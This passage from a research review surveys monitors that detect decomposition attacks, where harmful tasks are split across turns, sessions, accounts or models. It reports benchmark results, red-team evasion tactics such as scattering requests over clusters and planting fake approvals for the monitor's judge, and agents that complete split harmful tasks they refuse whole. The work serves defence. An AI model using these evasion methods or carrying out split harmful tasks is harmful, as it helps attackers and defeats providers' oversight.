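| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.3% | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, whole conversation, alarm if any of three checks finds a problem | 47.1% | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, last four turns only | 36.2% | 3.4% |

The Llama results suggest that more context helps but isn't enough by itself, although the two versions also used different instructions. When Hu and colleagues replaced the second network with a simple average of the message summaries, recall fell to 75.6% and the false positive rate rose to 4.6%. As with the Gemini probes, averaging hid evidence that was concentrated in a few places. *Cognitive Firewall* (2026) cites an analysis that reached the same conclusion about averaging risk scores across turns.

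The hierarchical detector had an advantage over the general-purpose models because its training data included many of the same types of attack as the test. The researchers removed conversations that shared text with the training set, but this left similarities in how the attacks work. The comparison therefore reflects the benefits of both specialised training and the detector's design.

The monitor reads at most 256 tokens of each message and keeps only the latest 24 messages from the user and the model combined, or about twelve exchanges. In a longer conversation, it drops the attacker's earlier messages. It also leaves out the model's final reply, so it may miss a harmful answer to an innocent-looking last message.

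### When to interrupt

An operator also has to decide how early a monitor should raise the alarm. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) gives an example from the record of an AI agent's work. An alarm at message 1 would be far too early and would disrupt the agent needlessly. An alarm at message 71 would be too late because the agent would already have completed the harmful task. Alarms at message 25 and around message 68 would both be acceptable, so the benchmark marks the harm as an interval. The interval starts with an action by the agent, since the user's request does no harm until the agent acts on it.

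TurnGate, another detector from 2026, concentrates on this decision. According to *Cognitive Firewall*, TurnGate reads the conversation together with the reply the model is about to give, and blocks the first reply that would make the harm possible. THRD, by contrast, checks a reply only after the user has received it, which is too late if that reply completes the request. *Cognitive Firewall* itself runs three separate checks before the model answers and another on the finished reply. It criticises both TurnGate and THRD for reducing the whole conversation to one score.

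*Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) proposes TrajSafe, a monitor that reads the conversation at each turn and, instead of blocking it, gives the assistant written advice before it replies. This is meant to avoid the unnecessary refusals that a more aggressive monitor can cause. A false alarm may then make the answer more cautious without ending the conversation, but the protection depends on the assistant following the advice.

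## Tasks split across one user's separate sessions

Conversation monitors lose their evidence when the user opens a new session. A running score resets to zero, and a classifier that reads the whole history receives only the new conversation.

Monitors do much better when they have all the parts. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* put every part of a harmful task, three to thirteen requests in all, into one continuous record of an agent's work. On these decomposition attacks, monitors that judged the agent's actions separated harmful records from harmless ones with an AUC of 0.95, though they were poor at locating when the harm began.

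*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) measured how much an attacker gains from separate sessions. It gave nine models the parts of two harmful tasks in three ways: in a single prompt, over the turns of one conversation, and in a new session for each part. An attack counted as successful if the combined results earned at least half the points on a checklist for the finished task. The average success rate was 18.7% with one prompt, 26% in one conversation and 37.4% in separate sessions. Splitting made little difference for two of the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4.

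### Hard parts and harmful parts

Many harmful tasks combine a difficult but harmless part with an easy but harmful one. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) showed that an attacker can send the difficult part to a highly capable frontier model, which has no reason to refuse it, and the harmful part to a weaker model with little safety training.

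In the formal version, the attacker has a set of models. At each step, the attacker chooses a model and a prompt based on the outputs so far. The attacker wins if an output passes a fixed test. The attacker must be unable to produce that output without the models, because otherwise they would add nothing.

One experiment used 300 programming tasks, each requiring working code with a particular security flaw. Claude 3 Opus alone succeeded on none of them, and Llama 2 70B alone on about 3%. When Claude wrote ordinary code and Llama added the flaw, they succeeded on 43%. The gain was smaller for Mistral 7B, which succeeded on 24% alone and 50% with Claude.

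In another experiment, the weak model generated harmless tasks related to the harmful one and used the frontier model's solutions as examples. For hacking scripts, this raised Mixtral 8x7B's success rate from 11% to 22%. GPT-4 graded the results of both experiments. All these models are now far out of date, but the argument still applies wherever the best guarded models are more capable than the unguarded ones.

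The frontier model in the first experiment wrote only ordinary code, so stricter refusals and output filters wouldn't have stopped the attack. A memory of the user's earlier sessions wouldn't have helped much either, because the frontier model's provider received one normal request per task. Per-user memory is useful when the attacker sends the same provider several requests that look suspicious together.

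### How much the answers reveal

Most filters judge whether an individual answer is acceptable. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, proposed measuring how far all the answers together advance an attacker towards forbidden knowledge. They define impermissible information leakage as:

leakage = p₁ × log(p₁ / p₀)

Here p₀ is the probability that the attacker assigns to the correct answer to a forbidden question before using the model, and p₁ is the probability afterwards. If an attacker starts by guessing among four options (25%) and ends up 90% sure of the right one, the leakage is 0.9 × ln(3.6), or about 1.15. Multiplying by p₁ gives less weight to increases that leave the probability small. A rise from 10% to 90% scores about 2, while a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% scores about 0.02, although both are ninefold.

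To test the measure, the researchers used small models as attackers and treated the probabilities each model assigned to the answer options as its beliefs. The questions came from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. A larger model answered the attackers' queries, and Llama Guard 3 filtered its input and output. With Llama 8B as the attacker, decomposition leaked an average of 0.59 for biology questions, compared with 0.28 for an automated jailbreak. The filter also flagged decomposition less often, 0.03 times per attack compared with 0.13. Decomposition leaked more in all four comparisons, though one difference wasn't statistically significant.

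Glukhov and colleagues then worked out what a guarantee of safety would require. Their condition, information censorship, is that the expected leakage over k questions must stay below a fixed limit, even for the worst possible attacker. When the questions come in separate sessions, the service can't adjust an answer to take account of earlier ones, so it has to limit every answer individually. If each answer leaks at most ε, then:

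total leakage ≤ kε + D

D accounts for dependence between the answers and is zero in the simplest cases. When D is zero, the service can limit each answer's leakage to 0.01 to keep the total from exceeding 1 over 100 questions.

This greatly limits what honest users can learn. The researchers' example of a safe system gives the real answer with probability ε divided by the most that any one answer could leak, and otherwise gives an empty answer. If that maximum is 0.5 and ε is 0.01, users get a real answer 2% of the time. The researchers also proved that, in any system that meets the condition for single answers, an honest user can learn much more than ε only if the subject differs enough from the forbidden one, or if the answer would lead an attacker towards a permitted conclusion.

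A company couldn't apply this rule exactly, because leakage depends on what each attacker already believes. But the calculation helps explain why memory is useful. A service without it has to treat every question as if it might be one of 100 from the same attacker, whereas a service that keeps a record of each user could answer most questions normally and restrict only users who have received answers that together reveal too much.

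### A precedent from image classifiers

*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) uses per-account records to protect image classifiers. An attacker typically has to submit thousands of nearly identical versions of an image to find a slight change that makes the classifier mislabel it.

Their detector stored a compact numerical summary of each image an account submitted, then compared each new image with the 50 most similar ones in the account's history. If the new image was too similar to those 50 on average, the service cancelled the account. The researchers set the threshold to flag 0.1% of ordinary images. Two standard attacks triggered an average of 288 and 6,377 detections before succeeding, so an attacker would have needed hundreds or thousands of accounts to alter one image.

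The defence also held up fairly well when the researchers tried to disguise the queries. But Feng, Fawaz and colleagues later defeated it and three other stateful defences in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023). Every rejection or ban gives the attacker some information about the detector, and their attacks used this information to adapt. Success rates against the best of these defences had been close to zero, but the adapted attacks reached almost 100% against all four.

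Language model monitors also need testing against attackers who adapt to them. The detection method doesn't transfer well to language models because the parts of a split task may have little in common, so a monitor needs a different way to identify relevant earlier messages.

### From suspicious prompts to suspicious users

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) introduces a test for such monitors, called Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses. The test needed questions that a guarded model would refuse, since otherwise an attacker could simply ask them. The questions also had to be too hard for weak models but answerable by a strong model without safeguards. WMDP didn't qualify because Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of its questions without refusing.

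The researchers had GPT-4.1 rewrite WMDP questions into 4,800 more dangerous candidates. They kept the 4,042 whose answers several strong models agreed on, and then the 1,227 of those that Claude refused. After they removed questions that weaker models could answer, only 50 biology questions and some cybersecurity questions remained. The agreed answers could be wrong, because agreement between models is only a proxy for an expert's judgement.

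Decomposition was especially useful against models that refused consistently. GPT-5 gave the right answer to 1.3% of the biology questions when asked directly. The best jailbreak raised this to 18.7%, while decomposition let the attacker answer 50.6% correctly. Against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best jailbreak did slightly better than decomposition. Some correct answers were probably guesses, since the questions were multiple choice.

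To test detection, the researchers counted prompts from attacks on the new questions as harmful, and prompts from the same procedure applied to WMDP questions as harmless. They tested Llama Guard 3 8B before and after training it on a fifth of the prompts.

| Detector | What it judged | AUC for jailbreaks | AUC for decomposed prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | One prompt | 0.71 | 0.60 |
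| Llama Guard 3 8B, trained on the attacks | One prompt | 0.89 | 0.76 |

Before training, the detector was only slightly better than chance on decomposed prompts. Training helped, but its benefit may be limited because a student could ask exactly the same question as an attacker. The harmless prompts were also about hazardous subjects, so the test may have been harder than separating attacks from everyday conversations.

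The researchers then considered two ways to judge a user's whole history. A rolling window holds only the latest prompts, fewer than 100, so an old prompt drops out even if it was highly suspicious. Their alternative was to score every prompt with the trained Llama Guard and keep the 30 most suspicious in a buffer. A second classifier then reads those 30 together and decides whether the user is harmful.

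In simulations with 10 to 400 earlier prompts per user, the buffer raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 when Llama 3 70B was the second classifier. With the trained 8B model in that role, the AUC rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. The researchers attribute the difference to the larger model learning better from the text in its prompt. Both gains appear to be relative to judging prompts one at a time, so they don't measure the buffer's advantage over a rolling window.

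The buffer also depends on the scores used to select its prompts. At an AUC of 0.76, a harmless prompt scores higher than a harmful one about a quarter of the time, so some harmful prompts may never enter the buffer. Mixing harmless traffic with an attack lowered the precision of every classifier the researchers tested, even with the buffer.

### Keeping an inventory for each user

Isak and Dressman's monitor, Magnet, records what a user has obtained. Experts first list the components that each kind of attack requires. After each session, a language model reads the assistant's outputs and identifies any listed components, which Magnet adds to the user's inventory. Magnet raises an alarm when the inventory contains a large enough share of the components for any one attack. In the "maple" example, five sessions would add five letters to the inventory, and unrelated conversations would add nothing.

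They compared this with two other detectors on 336 test cases. One judged each session alone, and the other kept the 20 most suspicious messages from all the user's sessions.

| Detector | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Each session judged alone | 44.6% | 96.2% |
| Buffer of 20 messages | 72.0% | 94.5% |
| Inventory of components | 75.0% | About 95% |

(The last precision figure is calculated from the published recall and F1 score, a combined measure of recall and precision.)

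Most of the improvement came from using evidence from several sessions. The inventory's advantage over the buffer was only three percentage points, or about five attacks if half of the test cases were attacks. The inventory lost less recall than the buffer in a test that filled the history with repeated messages, which can push other evidence out of a buffer. At the highest level of repetition, the buffer's recall had fallen from 59% to 43%, and the inventory's from 73% to 66%.

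Like the signature lists in early intrusion detectors, the inventory covers only attacks that someone has described in advance. It also never removes a component, so a security teacher who uses the service for years could collect enough of them to trigger an alarm. The test didn't measure how often this would happen.

The buffer design came from *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026), which also tested a monitor that read the full log of all sessions. When the researchers rewrote the attacks to make them harder to recognise, recall fell sharply for the full-log monitor and the one that judged sessions separately, but the monitor with a buffer maintained its recall. Giving a monitor more history may therefore not help unless something selects the relevant parts.

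### Agents that change files and databases

When the model is an agent, the parts of a split task may be actions in other software. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) introduced DecompBench, a set of 253 harmful tasks involving systems such as databases, code repositories and file storage. Nearly half concern financial crime or tampering with audit records.

They gave each task to seven agents, first as a single request and then as three to nine subtasks, clearing the conversation history before each subtask. The agents' changes to files and databases remained, so later subtasks could build on them. The table shows the results for the six agents that usually refused the tasks when given as single requests, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

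| | Whole task | Split task |
|---|---|---|
| Agent refused | 88.3% to 96.4% | 5.5% to 16.6% |
| Agent completed the task | At most 2.8% | 42.7% to 68.3% |

A split task counts as refused if the agent refused even one subtask. The seventh agent, Qwen3-Coder-30B, refused only 23.8% of the whole tasks and 1.8% of the split ones. For all seven agents, most failures on split tasks came from mistakes in carrying them out, and refusals accounted for at most 32.1%.

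The researchers also showed the subtasks individually to three safety classifiers, which labelled about 97% of them harmless. The average task had six subtasks, so if the remaining 3% were spread at random, a classifier would flag at least one subtask in about a sixth of the tasks.

DecompBench didn't test a monitor with memory, but it measured success mainly by inspecting the files and databases that the agents had changed. A company that runs the systems that hold them may therefore have evidence that the AI provider lacks. Isak and Dressman make a similar distinction. A reviewer can examine the combined result if an attacker adds harmful code to a shared project piece by piece, but if the attacker combines the answers elsewhere, the provider has to reconstruct the result from its own records.

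### The 2025 espionage campaign

The best-known real case is a cyber espionage campaign that used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic disclosed the campaign in November 2025. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group and confirms a handful of successful intrusions.

The attackers' software divided each intrusion into technical jobs, such as scanning a network or checking stolen passwords, and assigned them to separate instances of Claude Code. The attackers claimed to work for cybersecurity firms to make the jobs look defensive. Their software tracked the attack's progress and combined the sessions' results. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

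Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025, explaining only that "the sustained nature of the attack triggered detection". Over the next ten days, investigators mapped the operation and banned accounts as they identified them. At its peak, the campaign made thousands of requests at a sustained rate of several per second. A service can detect such a rate without interpreting the requests, but Anthropic doesn't say in its report whether the rate led to the detection.

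The report also leaves out how many accounts and sessions the attackers used, how long they had been active before Anthropic noticed, and how investigators connected the accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* credits the discovery to evidence combined from separate sessions. Investigators probably needed such evidence to map the campaign, but Anthropic's report doesn't establish that it led to the first detection.

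Brown and colleagues cite the bans as evidence that providers can act against split attacks at the account level, but they note that the report doesn't explain how the attackers distributed their activity. If most of it came from one account, that user's history might have been enough to reveal the campaign. If the attackers spread it over many accounts, Anthropic would have had to link those accounts first, which isn't possible in the situation studied in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026).

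## Monitors that join evidence from many accounts

A service that can't tell which accounts belong to the same person can still compare the requests those accounts send. The parts of a cyberattack often have something in common, such as the system they involve, even when each part looks like ordinary engineering work. In May 2026, Brown and colleagues described a monitor that uses these similarities to find related requests across all of a service's accounts as the requests arrive.

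They first tested an ordinary monitor, GPT-4.1 mini with a safety prompt, which judged one agent's context at a time. The agents were attempting capture-the-flag exercises, in which people practise hacking by breaking into deliberately vulnerable software. When an attacker split an exercise into steps within one context, the monitor caught nearly every attempt, with a modest false positive rate. When the attacker gave the steps to agents in separate accounts, it caught only about a fifth. The distributed attacks also got further before the monitor flagged them. They could carry out almost the whole exploit, while attacks within one context had, on average, only just gained access to the target.

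### How the monitor groups requests

The stateful version keeps the ordinary monitor and adds a memory shared by all accounts. Each request goes through these steps:

1. The ordinary monitor reads the request and the conversation so far, and gives them a suspiciousness score from 0 to 1.
2. An embedding model converts the same text into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
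3. The system compares the embedding with the centre of every existing cluster, a group of related requests. If the closest centre is similar enough, the request joins that cluster and shifts its centre slightly. Otherwise, the request starts a new cluster.
4. The cluster stores the text and its score, unless it already holds an identical copy, and ranks its contents by score.
5. If the request or the cluster is suspicious enough, a language model reads the request together with the most suspicious earlier entries and decides whether to refuse it. All other requests go through.

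A single request can trigger the final check if its score is high but below the level for immediate refusal. A cluster can also trigger it with combined evidence from several sessions, provided that it has at least k earlier entries above a minimum score and its k highest scores add up to more than a threshold. For example, if k is 5, the minimum is 0.3 and the threshold is 1.8, five requests that each score 0.4 add up to 2.0 and trigger the check. A stateless filter that acts only above 0.8 would pass all five. Brown and colleagues tuned the real values on separate data.

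The final check also receives the source session of each entry. It is instructed to give more weight to evidence that recurs in different sessions than to repetition within one, and not to refuse a request just because someone mentions vulnerabilities or security exercises.

Like the running totals used within a single conversation, a cluster has no evidence to add up if every request scores zero.

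### Why the monitor doesn't regroup everything

A service could instead regroup all its stored conversations whenever a new request arrived. That means comparing every conversation with every other one, so with N conversations and embeddings of d numbers, the work grows in proportion to dN². Comparing only the new request with every stored conversation reduces this to dN. Brown and colleagues compare it with M cluster centres instead, so the cost of each request is:

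T = O(1) + O(dM + M log M) + q·C

The O( ) notation describes how the amount of computation grows. O(1) is the ordinary monitor's check, whose computation doesn't depend on how much the service has stored. The dM term is the comparison with the cluster centres, and M log M is for sorting the results. C is the computation needed for the final language-model check, and q is 1 if the request triggers that check and 0 otherwise.

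Suppose a service has grouped a million stored conversations into 5,000 clusters and represents each conversation as an embedding of 1,000 numbers. Comparing a new request with the cluster centres would take 5 million multiplications. Searching every stored conversation would take a billion, and regrouping everything would take about a quadrillion.

Most of the extra delay comes from the final check, which few requests trigger. In the tests, about 99% of requests took hardly any longer than with the ordinary monitor.

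### Results in simulated traffic

Brown and colleagues hid 50 distributed attacks among recorded conversations with coding and web agents, and repeated the test with five different samples of harmless traffic. Both monitors used GPT-4.1 mini. The test treated hacking exercises as forbidden and ordinary programming and defensive security work as allowed, though the researchers weren't arguing that real services should refuse hacking exercises.

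| Harmless conversations for each attack conversation | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |

The stateful monitor did better than the standard monitor in both settings, but it needed a higher false positive rate when there was more harmless traffic. With ten harmless conversations for each attack conversation, it caught more than 85% of campaigns at a false positive rate of about 3%. With a hundred, it caught 85.0% at a rate of 4.30%, while the standard monitor needed a rate of 9.01% to catch as many. Attacks probably make up far less than one in a hundred conversations at a large provider, and the tests don't show how well the monitor would work there. According to the paper's abstract,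 the stateful monitor's advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows very large, but the figures in the table can't confirm this because the two settings have different false positive rates.

The stateful monitor also reduced the time to detection. With the larger background, it took 25.4 harmful steps, apparently at the 99th percentile, about a third fewer than the 37.2 for a standard monitor that caught 68.3% of campaigns. Part of this improvement comes from missing fewer campaigns, because the measure counts a missed campaign as caught at the very end.

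The standard monitor did much better here than in the first experiment, where it caught only about a fifth of distributed attacks. The paper doesn't explain the difference. Part of it may come from the scoring, which counts a whole campaign as caught after one refusal. Comparing the two monitors is therefore more informative than looking at either one's recall alone.

### Two months of attacks on the monitor

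Six people, including authors of the paper, then spent two months trying to get past successive versions of the monitor. They made more than 100,000 attacks in 2,985 sessions, using 1,159 user IDs. They could see the monitor's suspiciousness scores and cluster assignments, and could clear its memory to start again.

Brown and colleagues found two main weaknesses. First, changes to names and vocabulary could scatter one attack over several neighbouring clusters, so evidence built up more slowly in each. They responded by assigning each request to a set of related clusters instead of only the nearest one. Second, ambiguous examples stayed in a cluster's memory for too long and caused false alarms. The final version removes duplicates and shows the language model only the highest-scoring entries.

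Some attacks targeted the language model that makes the final decision, for example by putting fake approvals in the text it would read. The monitor caught these attacks in 528 of 644 sessions (82%). *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* describes a related danger. When a monitor reads several sessions together, text that is harmless in each session can combine to form an instruction to the monitor.

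The monitor was also useful against ordinary jailbreaks. People developing a jailbreak tended to reuse variants of it, even after switching user IDs, so the monitor could compare several versions. It flagged requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions. Within a single conversation, the flagging rate rose at first but leveled off as the conversation grew longer. The monitor also caught all 29 attempts to split a task within one conversation.

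The monitor changed during the exercise, so these catch rates don't describe the final version alone. The six people working on the same set of exercises may also have repeated themselves more than unrelated attackers would. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that someone who works hard to disguise the subtasks can still hide evidence and complete part of an attack.

### Other ways to group the evidence

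Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, instead search past requests for ones that serve the same goal. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TwinGate*, also look for a shared goal, but their system can block a request without calling a language model. Magnet, Isak and Dressman's inventory of components, could cover several accounts if the service could link them.

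| Monitor | What it stores | What triggers a flag | Traffic used in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online clusters | Cluster centres and the most suspicious conversations in each cluster | A language model's verdict, once a request or cluster is suspicious enough | Generated attacks among recorded agent conversations |
| Magnet | A list for each user of the attack components obtained | The user has a set share of the components for one attack | Generated attacks, with some real ChatGPT conversations among the harmless cases |
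| Goal-based retrieval | The text and embedding of each past request | A language model's verdict on the request and its closest matches | Tasks split by a model, plus a search test with 50,000 real ChatGPT messages |
| TwinGate | Two embeddings and a decision for each past request | One earlier request that appears to have the same goal | 3.62 million requests from public datasets and tasks split by models |

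### Combining inventories

Magnet fills its inventory from the assistant's output, not the user's requests. Isak and Dressman argue that a user can easily invent an innocent reason for a request, but that disguising what the assistant produced is much harder.

One inventory could cover several accounts if the service knew which ones to include. If it combined the sessions of every customer, the inventory would soon contain all the listed components and the alarm would be meaningless. Magnet can therefore only combine accounts that have already been linked, whereas a cluster monitor uses the similarity of the requests themselves.

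Isak and Dressman tested Magnet only on attackers who used a single user ID, so they did not measure how it performs against attacks spread across accounts. They suggest that future work could link accounts through payment details, device fingerprints, login tokens and IP addresses. Their test attacks also covered only two subjects, phishing and improvised incendiary devices.

### Searching for a shared goal

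Standard embeddings put texts about the same subject close together, but the parts of one task may concern different subjects. Someone building a robot might ask about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration. Liao and colleagues therefore retrained a small embedding model on tasks already divided into parts. The training pulled parts of the same task together and pushed parts of different tasks apart.

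For each new request, this model finds up to five of the closest past requests. A general-purpose language model then reads them all, infers the most likely overall task and labels it harmful or harmless. It is instructed to choose "harmless" if the requests share no coherent purpose.

The retrained model was better at finding related requests than much larger embedding models. In a test with reworded requests, its first ten results contained 64.9% of the related parts on average. The best competitor, which had more than 25 times as many parameters, found 58.8%.

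The language model's final verdict depended on how many related requests it received. As the judge, Llama 3.1 8B caught 49.5% of the harmful requests with one retrieved request and 76.5% with five. With five, it also wrongly flagged 9.0% of the harmless requests. Qwen3 14B wrongly flagged only 3.5% of the harmless requests but caught only 58.5% of the harmful ones.

The researchers also skipped the search and gave each judge up to five other parts of the same task. Llama's recall rose only to 77.5%, the highest of any judge in this test. Finding the right requests therefore wasn't enough, because Llama still missed more than a fifth of the harmful ones.

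This test made detection easier than it would be in practice. The stored requests all came from split tasks, with no everyday traffic among them. The search could also return any other part of the task, including parts an attacker might not have sent yet. A live monitor would have no related requests to find when the first part arrived.

In a separate test, Liao and colleagues added 50,000 real ChatGPT messages to the stored requests. The closest match still came from the right task 95.7% of the time. When they also added five similar requests from other tasks for each search, the rate fell to 77.2%. They chose these decoys with their own embedding model, which made the test especially hard for that model.

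In the hardest version, which included further competing tasks, the closest match was correct for 51.3% to 62.2% of harmful requests across the five embedding models, compared with 88.0% to 95.7% of harmless ones. Similar requests were therefore a bigger problem than the amount of traffic. The researchers tested only the search in this larger collection, so it is unclear how many false alarms the wrong matches would cause. They present the method as a way to select cases for further attention, not as a complete defence.

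### TwinGate

Sun and colleagues assume that a service has no reliable information about who sent a request. TwinGate gives each request two embeddings. The first, s, comes from a standard model and represents the literal meaning. The second, z, comes from a model trained to represent the goal behind the request. TwinGate then compares both with everything it has stored:

1. If s nearly matches an earlier request, TwinGate repeats its decision on that request.
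2. If s has no such match but z is close enough to the z of any earlier request, TwinGate blocks the new request.
3. If neither matches, TwinGate allows the request.

The second step doesn't check whether the earlier request was harmful. It relies on training to place parts of the same malicious task close together and keep harmless requests apart. For each malicious request i, the training tries to reduce this quantity:

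L(i) = −average over p of log [ exp(z(i)·z(p)/τ) / Σ exp(z(i)·z(j)/τ) ]

Here p runs over the other parts of the same malicious task, and the sum covers every other request j in the training batch. The constant τ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect L(i), which falls when parts of the same task move closer together and further from everything else. Sun and colleagues calculate L(i) only for malicious requests, so training never pulls harmless requests towards each other. A version that also grouped harmless requests performed much worse.

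The first step matters because people often ask the same harmless question. Without it, the second person's question would match the first person's, and TwinGate could block it. But if TwinGate wrongly blocks a question, this step also makes it block near-copies from other users.

The malicious tasks came from publicly available safety tests. Sun and colleagues had three models split the tasks into parts, and kept only the splits whose combined answers were rated harmful and usable. They tested TwinGate on tasks that weren't in its training data, and presented the requests in a fixed order so that it could judge each one using only those before it. TwinGate caught more than 76% of the malicious tasks while blocking fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. A monitor that read a window of recent requests had competitive recall but flagged more than 10% of harmless requests. Its designers intended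 it for single conversations, so mixed traffic put it at a disadvantage.

An attack counted as caught if TwinGate blocked at least one part. Since the first part has nothing to match, the attacker always receives some answers. On average, TwinGate first blocked a request at position 2.65 in the sequence, after the attacker had received between one and two answers. Requiring two matching requests instead of one lowered recall from 77% to 73%, and requiring three lowered it to 51%. Requiring more matches also delayed the first block.

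TwinGate compares each new request with every stored one, which Brown and colleagues thought would take too much computation. But on four graphics processors, TwinGate handled more than 1,700 requests per second, compared with about 200 for filters based on language models with around 7 billion parameters. One processor with 40 GB of memory could hold six million past requests without slowing down. At seven million, the slowest 1% of requests took more than 840 milliseconds.

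Six million requests is only about an hour of traffic at TwinGate's top speed. When its memory is full, the system merges similar entries and gives priority to those matched most recently. Sun and colleagues tested this with the parts of each attack spread as far apart as possible. Performance held up well when the memory had room for a quarter of the requests, but dropped noticeably at 15% and severely at 10%. At the one-quarter ratio, one processor's memory would cover about four hours of traffic at full speed. A provider could extend that period by adding memory, but an attacker could still wait longer between requests.

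The team also tested attackers who adapted to the system. An automated attacker succeeded about 99% of the time with no defence and 9% of the time against TwinGate. Rewording each request raised this to 16%, and an attacker with a complete copy of the trained model reached 18%. Attempts to fill the memory with misleading requests didn't noticeably increase false alarms.

This result is encouraging, but the automated attacker used the same framework that produced the attacks in the training data. TwinGate did almost as well when the researchers left one of the three task-splitting models out of training, but this is weaker evidence than success against a different kind of attack. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, a later paper with the same lead author, retested TwinGate and a monitor modelled on the one from Brown and colleagues. Both blocked almost nothing when held to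 the paper's limits on false alarms.

### Evidence from real traffic

The strongest evidence from real traffic concerns model extraction, a different kind of misuse in which people collect a model's answers to train a copy of it. They can divide this work among many accounts. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) tested whether a service could detect such campaigns by examining its accounts together. Monitors that examined each account separately detected none of the campaigns, because every account looked ordinary by itself.

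Monitors that examined the accounts together caught most campaigns that drew their prompts from a generated dataset on one topic, such as MetaMathQA, a collection of maths questions. The best method caught 80% of the campaigns that used MetaMathQA, with a false alarm rate of 1%. It typically identified only a few of the accounts in a campaign, but these almost certainly belonged to it, and human reviewers could start from them.

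Normal traffic also changed over time, so a threshold set once on the early weeks didn't keep false alarms at the intended rate later. The researchers therefore recalibrated it using the previous four weeks. Even then, the monitors missed campaigns that covered a broad range of subjects or used prompts from real users, because those accounts' combined traffic looked much like everyone else's.

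## What memory cannot show when accounts cannot be linked

A monitor that compares requests from many accounts can detect that certain answers would fit together, but it can't determine from the requests alone whether anyone is combining them. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, from August 2026, works out how much this matters when an attacker can open accounts that the service can't link.

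### Linked requests and pooled answers

The paper distinguishes between the requests that a service can link, through a shared login or technical data such as timing, and the people who pool the answers. The two often don't match. An attacker with five accounts pools the answers from all five, while many people may use the same login without ever sharing the answers they get.

Suppose five accounts each ask for one letter of "maple". In one case, one player controls all five accounts and writes down the letters. In the other, five strangers each want one letter for their own puzzle. The messages, account details and arrival times are the same in both cases.

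A monitor receives the same first message in both worlds, so it makes the same decision. It then receives the same second message with the same history, and so on, so all its decisions match. (If it uses random numbers, suppose it draws the same ones in both worlds.) No monitor of this traffic can therefore tell the two worlds apart, even though, if it allows all five requests, only the first world contains a player with the whole word. Blocking everything would stop the attack, but the monitor still couldn't determine which world it was in.

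Further analysis of the same traffic can't show whether the requests came from one person or several. The service can read the model's replies, compute embeddings, inspect the model's activations or use a stronger model to judge the requests, but the results depend only on the requests and are the same in either case. A payment record or an identity document can help because it adds information that the requests don't contain.

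This argument shows that identical traffic can lead to different outcomes. Real attacks may still differ from innocent use, and a monitor can use any difference to tell them apart. When a service finds no such difference, the practical issue is how many innocent requests it must block.

### The price of blocking without linkage

To find the best possible protection, the researchers imagined an ideal defender with unlimited computing power and the complete history of requests. It knows exactly which requests the service can link and what each request would contribute to each harmful task, but it doesn't know who pools the answers.

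This defender can stop a task by blocking any one of its steps. But other people ask for the same things for harmless reasons, and it will block some of them too. The cheapest step to block is the one with the fewest benign lookalikes. Let D be the number of lookalikes for each task's cheapest step, added up over all the tasks, and let B be the average number of benign requests that the defender blocks during one attack campaign. Then:

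lowest attack success = max(0, 1 − B/D)

The result depends on these assumptions:

- The attacker chooses the requests and accounts in advance and tries each step once.
- The attacker needs every step and has no other route to the result.
- Each benign lookalike matches only one step of one task.
- Nothing the defender can observe makes the attacker's request stand out from its lookalikes.
- The defender knows which step of each task is cheapest to block.

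For example, suppose the step with the fewest benign lookalikes has 4 in one task and 6 in another, so D is 10. The defender tosses a coin once for the whole campaign. On heads, it blocks every request for both steps, which stops both tasks but also blocks 10 benign requests. On tails, it blocks nothing. On average, it blocks 5 benign requests and each task succeeds half the time, which matches the formula.

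The defender can't do better by choosing more carefully which requests to block. At the step with four benign lookalikes, each of the five requests is equally likely to be the attacker's. If the defender blocks one at random, it stops the attacker with probability 1/5 and blocks a benign request with probability 4/5. However many it blocks, it blocks four benign requests on average for every attack it stops.

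Using a single coin for both tasks also keeps the attacker's chance of completing at least one of them at 50%. With separate coins, each task would still succeed half the time, but the attacker would complete at least one 75% of the time.

The defender does much better if it can recognise benign users. Suppose most harmless requests for a step come from an established group of accounts, while the attacker uses new ones. The defender can then allow the established accounts and block the new ones, so it blocks far fewer benign users for each attack it stops. Repeated attempts reduce this advantage, because each one gives the attacker another chance to obtain a missing piece.

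### Ninety-one tasks and their lookalikes

To quantify the theory, the researchers generated 500 programming tasks with an unauthorised purpose and used nine of them to develop the procedure. Two commercial models refused all the remaining 491 when asked directly. A smaller model without safety refusals then divided each task into parts and combined the commercial service's answers to those parts. The researchers kept the 262 tasks that this model could complete only with those answers.

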